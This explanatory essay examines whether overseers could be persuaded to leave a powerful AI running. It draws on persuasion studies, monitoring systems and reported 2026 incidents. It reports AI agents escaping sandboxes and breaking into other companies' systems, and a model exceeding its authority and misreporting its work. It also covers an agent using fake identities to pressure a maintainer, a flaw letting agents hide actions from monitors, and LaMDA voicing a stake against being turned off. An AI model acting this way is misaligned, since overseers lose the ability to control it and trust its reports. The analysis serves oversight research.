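This makes the finding much weaker evidence about ordinary training. But Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so the table still shows how those models affected those evaluators. A model that can't work out the truth, and whose judge can't check it, can earn more reward only by becoming more convincing. A similar situation may arise without any error in the code if an operator rewards a system for reports that the operator's staff can't verify.

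### Labels and warnings

Telling people that a message comes from an AI does very little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about policy shifted readers' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Labeling the messages as written by an AI, labeling them as written by a person, or leaving them unlabeled made no significant difference, although 94.6% of the people who saw a label believed it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, reports more mixed results. In one experiment, people rated arguments as less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI than when they were labeled as written by a person, though a reader can rate an argument poorly and still change their mind because of it.

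Telling people what the AI is trying to do helps more. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. On a 100-point scale, support rose by 12.6 points with no label, by 13.1 with a prominent label identifying the chatbot as an AI, and by only 6.3 when people also saw the chatbot's instructions to argue for the policy and conceal that aim. At least 98% of people in every group recognised the chatbot as an AI, so the label by itself gave them almost no new information, and the same would be true for an overseer.

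A general warning may be enough to reduce an AI's influence on people's views. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present only one side. Across two experiments, warnings cut the change in participants' political views by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 59%). Also telling participants which way the model would argue made no detectable difference. The warnings didn't clearly reduce overall trust in AI, which matters to an operator that wants its staff to keep using the system. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

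Shoppers were harder to protect. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the warning and labels removed only about a sixth of the persuasive chatbot's advantage over one that described the books neutrally. A hidden political motive may give people more reason to argue back than a sales pitch does. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants reported arguing back more when they had seen the chatbot's instructions.

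An overseer should resemble the voters more than the shoppers, because she knows that the system may try to stay on and that a mistake could be disastrous. Full disclosure halved AI's effect, but the 6.3 points that remained are close to the 6.9 that professional canvassers achieved with people who had received no warning. The two studies measured the effect differently, however. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also note that a disclosure may have less effect once people are used to seeing it, and an overseer might see the same warning every morning for years.

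### Working with the same system for months

Most persuasion experiments introduce people to an AI they have never used. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied repeated contact, though on a small scale. Participants answered hard questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with the same AI adviser for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth.

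| | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| People never learned the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

People soon stopped listening to a bad adviser if they found out the correct answers, but otherwise the adviser lost no influence, even if all the advice was bad. Liu and colleagues, however, found that quiz-takers grew warier of Claude as it proved unreliable, perhaps because wrong answers to trivia questions are easier to recognise.

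Overseers often won't find out whether they were right. If a system warns that shutting it down would black out a city and the overseer leaves it running, she never learns whether the warning was true. An operator could give overseers some of this feedback by planting false reports among the system's real ones and later telling them which were planted.

Feedback has a drawback, because it also builds trust in a system that is honest at first and deceives people later. In the first experiment, 24 people had an adviser that was right four times and then argued for a wrong answer in the fifth conversation. It persuaded them significantly more often than chance, as the cheap-talk models predict when a lie follows a record of honesty. The test was easy for the adviser, since the fifth question was always the one the person had felt least sure about. In a later experiment, AI advisers gained more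 from a good record than human advisers did.

Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, and that people who enjoy thinking hard about problems resisted best. The second finding might help an operator choose overseers, but nobody has shown that training can produce the same resistance. None of these studies compared people who are held accountable for mistakes with people who aren't. Five short conversations are also very different from months of daily work.

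The evidence about consulting others covers only AI advisers, such as the warden. Human colleagues might do better because they know the overseer and the system, or worse because the system has been talking to them too. In 2002, Yudkowsky suggested testing this with a committee of gatekeepers whom the AI could approach one at a time in secret. Each gatekeeper could tell the others what the AI had said, truthfully or not.

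## Real cases of AI systems being stopped and of systems arguing back

Developers stopped or held back AI systems several times in 2026. In each case in the table, the company itself made the decision.

| What stopped | Reason the company gave | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Its agents had attacked another company, and its next model might be a dangerous hacker | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
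| OpenAI's largest planned run of that kind | The same | Until 28 August |
| Training, testing and tool use by OpenAI's most capable models | A model in training had reached the internet | 11 days from 20 September |
| Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | It exceeded its authority and misreported its work | Planned for October, then shelved |
| Some of Anthropic's higher-risk training | Its models had broken into other organisations' systems | Several weeks, mostly over by 1 September |
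| Initial training of Anthropic's next model | The company wanted better security and alignment first | At least six weeks, from November to January |

### What the pauses involved and what they cost

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model that it was running with reduced safeguards.

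OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company first stopped running its most capable models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then examined each job before letting it restart. It also suspended reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing well, on the latest models it intended to release.

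OpenAI had a second reason for caution, which it announced on 7 August. Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official said OpenAI had told the administration about the delay voluntarily, so the government hadn't ordered it.

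OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures. The company estimates that its ongoing monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use.

The September pause began when a research model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from closed environments and reached the live internet, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October.

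OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in internal tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued a project without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users about its work, as quoted by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The company had been trying to make the model more persistent on difficult tasks, and had to weigh this against the risk that it would do things nobody had authorised. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool.

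An overseer who relies on a system's inaccurate account of its own work may see no reason to stop it, even if the system never argues with her.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic had suggested it didn't need to pause, crediting its guardrails with preventing the kind of misbehaviour that might require it to. Less than two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had paused parts of its work after incidents of its own and had already resumed most of it under new safeguards.

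Roon, a commentator many in the industry believe to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses but wrote that companies should act "proactively" next time, before anyone loses control (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's next delay fits that description. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would start training its next model at least six weeks late, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called it substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report). Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei wrote that setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays" (Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

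Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, although a share price can move for many reasons in a single day. It is hard to know how much the company gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date or will see the day training begins. Its author still believes the company did move something.

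These cases support the view that people could switch off a superhuman AI. People recognised a danger, had the authority to act and accepted a commercial loss. But apart from a suspension of Claude Fable 5 of about 18 days, they stopped training runs and held back unreleased models. They did not switch off anything that a hospital or a bank had come to depend on. Axios wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping", and Amodei considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

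The pauses provide much less evidence about whether an AI could manipulate people into leaving it on. In its posts about them, OpenAI doesn't describe any model trying to talk staff out of a pause, or having the chance to try.

### Finding out that a system needs stopping

OpenAI could presumably have stopped the agents' attack on Hugging Face at any time if it had known what they were doing. Its incident report describes how, in May, agents used Artifactory, a shared store of software packages, to communicate with one another in unexpected ways. In early July, agents compromised Artifactory and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several such warnings.

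The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face contained the attack, reported it to the police and disclosed it publicly on 16 July, without knowing whose AI was responsible. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. Until then, OpenAI could have switched the agents off but didn't know they were the attackers, and Hugging Face could only shut them out of its own systems.

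OpenAI took even longer to discover another intrusion. On 18 June, one of its models gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company didn't learn of this until August, at least 44 days later, so a working off switch was no use in the meantime.

Other developers have had similar trouble. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic discovered only after reviewing 141,000 test runs that Claude had broken into three organisations. If each break-in happened in a single, separate run, a random check of 1% of the runs would have had a 97% chance of missing all three (0.99³). After an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. The disclosure doesn't show when Google found out, but for about four months the public had no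 reason to demand that the company stop anything.

Automatic monitoring can be much faster. OpenAI's new system checks a model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

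This rule also makes persuasion harder. Because the teams pause when they are unsure, a system would gain nothing by only raising doubts. It would have to convince them that the alarm was false, or convince the automated investigators before any person heard about it.

In the September incident, the monitor alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. That delay was much shorter than the nine days OpenAI took to discover its own role in the Hugging Face attack after it began. But if the September alert was one of OpenAI's most urgent, the delay was still several times longer than the 30 minutes the company had set for such alerts in August.

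A system could also hide its actions from the monitor. This would be interference in Hinton's sense, and a system that managed it wouldn't need to persuade anyone. In October, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found a flaw that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its released products, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

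### How much authority people have granted

David Barber argued in 2023 that people didn't give AI systems the agency they would need to be dangerous. People have given them much more agency since then.

Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this estimate, so it could be wrong in either direction.

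Anthropic let METR's researchers review internal data and interview staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason. This is some outside evidence that AI is doing more of the work, but it doesn't support Anthropic's specific figure of 26%, because METR measured something else.

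In November Anthropic introduced a modest limit on the power it gives new AI systems. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained AI to research future models, partly to prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement. Even if Anthropic applies the rule strictly, it only delays this use by two weeks. Tech Trenches objects that the rule exempts safety research and that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety research.

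The best-known figure from outside the AI companies comes from McKinsey, a consultancy that advises businesses on adopting AI. It reported in August 2026 that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The figure is self-reported and counts an agent that drafts emails the same as one that moves money, so it shows that agents are spreading among large firms but not how much those firms let them do without approval. The share of firms reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%. Many firms seem to be giving agents more work before they can show that it pays, perhaps for fear of falling behind competitors.

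Ordinary customers are starting to oversee AI systems too. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), if OpenAI's monitor pauses a task that Astra is doing in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before Astra can continue. In programs that connect to Astra directly, the task stops instead. Stopping is safer, because a user waiting for the result already has a reason to approve the action and may need no persuading.

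### The maintainer who refused

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described an AI agent that tried to manipulate a real person. The institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

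One agent used fake online identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept its code, which Axios describes as malicious. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer decides whether to include it. The maintainer refused the code.

Fake identities work by making one opinion look like several. Suppose a maintainer thinks a change has a 10% chance of being worth accepting, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that each endorsement from an independent user doubles the odds. Five such endorsements would raise the odds to 32 to 9, a probability of 78%. If one agent wrote all five, they should count for no more than one, and the probability should rise only to 18%. A maintainer who can't tell the difference will be far too confident, even without believing any false claim about the code itself.

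This was manipulation of someone with the power to say no, and it happened outside a staged scenario like Anthropic's blackmail test. But the maintainer had no authority over the agent, and the agent wasn't trying to avoid being shut down. The maintainer could also inspect the code and had little to lose by turning down a stranger's contribution, advantages that an overseer might lack.

People have succeeded with the same tactic. In 2022, several accounts that were probably fake complained to the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, that he was working too slowly and should accept help. A contributor using the name Jia Tan gradually gained his trust and shared control of the project, then added a hidden back door in 2024. A Microsoft engineer discovered it after noticing that logins were taking about half a second too long. The attacker had spent more than two years on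 the project, so one refusal in a short test is encouraging but doesn't show what would happen if an agent could keep trying for that long.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI had difficulty withdrawing a popular AI product even though the product didn't resist. When the company launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying subscribers would be able to use GPT-4o again.

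There is no good evidence that GPT-4o was trying to survive, so this is not a clear case of an AI persuading people to keep it running. A simpler explanation is that rewarding a model for pleasing people during training can make them fond of it, even if the model has no goal that a shutdown would frustrate. OpenAI had already withdrawn an update in April 2025 because it made GPT-4o too flattering, and said that the company had given too much weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

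People also protest when companies withdraw products that can't talk. Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985 and brought the old one back after 79 days of complaints.

A system's behaviour could help to show whether users had simply become attached to it or it had been persuading them in order to survive. If GPT-4o had been trying to keep itself running, we would expect it to have become more insistent once it learned that OpenAI planned to withdraw it, and to have focused on people who could influence the decision. A model that is warm towards everyone, including people who only want help with a spreadsheet, shows neither sign. If users who were already attached to GPT-4o asked it to help them write a complaint, that would be only weak evidence that the model had a plan.

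The distinction matters less to the company trying to withdraw the product. OpenAI reversed its decision within about a day, and its managers didn't need to find GPT-4o persuasive to do that, as long as they cared about customers who did. A future system that did want to stay on could benefit from the same kind of loyalty, and training overseers to resist its arguments wouldn't help much against a campaign by its users.

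OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite new protests. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users were choosing the model each day by then, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. Users' attachment to the model delayed its withdrawal by six months but didn't prevent it, and the delay gave most users time to move to newer models.

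### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

The best-known case of an AI winning over an employee of the company that built it dates from 2022. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, was testing whether LaMDA, a language model designed for conversation, produced hateful or discriminatory language. After long conversations with it, he concluded that it was sentient. LaMDA had told him that being turned off "would be exactly like death for me". He argued that Google should ask for LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it, and later said he had introduced it to a lawyer at its request.

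His managers considered his evidence and rejected it. He went public in June 2022, after Google had put him on leave, and the company dismissed him in July for breaking its confidentiality rules.

Lemoine was sincere, and he gave up a well-paid job for his belief, a much larger sacrifice than researchers have asked of anyone in a persuasion experiment. His case shows that at least one technically trained person who worked with an AI every day could come to side with it against his employer.

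LaMDA probably wasn't trying to achieve this. Google wasn't about to switch it off, and Lemoine brought up its sentience himself, telling it he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient. A model trained to predict text tends to agree with a suggestion like that, and its talk of death may just have imitated machines in fiction.

Lemoine also lacked the power to decide what happened to LaMDA, and the people who had it weren't convinced. A system that talks to many people is likely to win over a few, even if it has little chance of persuading any particular overseer. So the fact that LaMDA persuaded Lemoine is weak evidence that it could have talked Google out of a shutdown. It is better evidence that a company should expect some of its own employees to plead for a system. The company should decide in advance how to hear them out without letting any one of them control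 whether the system is shut down.

### Manipulation that nobody noticed

None of these systems was superhuman in every area. Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected software and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, and LaMDA could hold a conversation. Hinton's prediction is about systems that would be better than people at nearly everything, including understanding the people they were talking to, so the failures of 2022 and 2026 don't refute it.

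The public record also overrepresents failed attempts. If an AI talks an overseer out of a shutdown, the result looks like an ordinary decision to carry on, and the overseer may think she changed her mind on her own. Suppose AI systems tried to manipulate overseers 100 times and succeeded 10 times. If people noticed half of the failures but only one in ten of the successes, we would know of 45 failures and one success, and the success rate would appear to be about 2% instead of 10%.

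That calculation doesn't show that any successes have occurred. But people have already overlooked incidents that should have been easier to find than a successful manipulation. The Straits Times reports that by late October 2026, after reviewing what its agents had done, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents of unauthorised activity. A break-in can leave traces on the computers that an agent entered. To find a successful manipulation, someone would have to read what a system told its overseers before they decided to leave it running, and then judge whether they would have made the same decision without hearing it.
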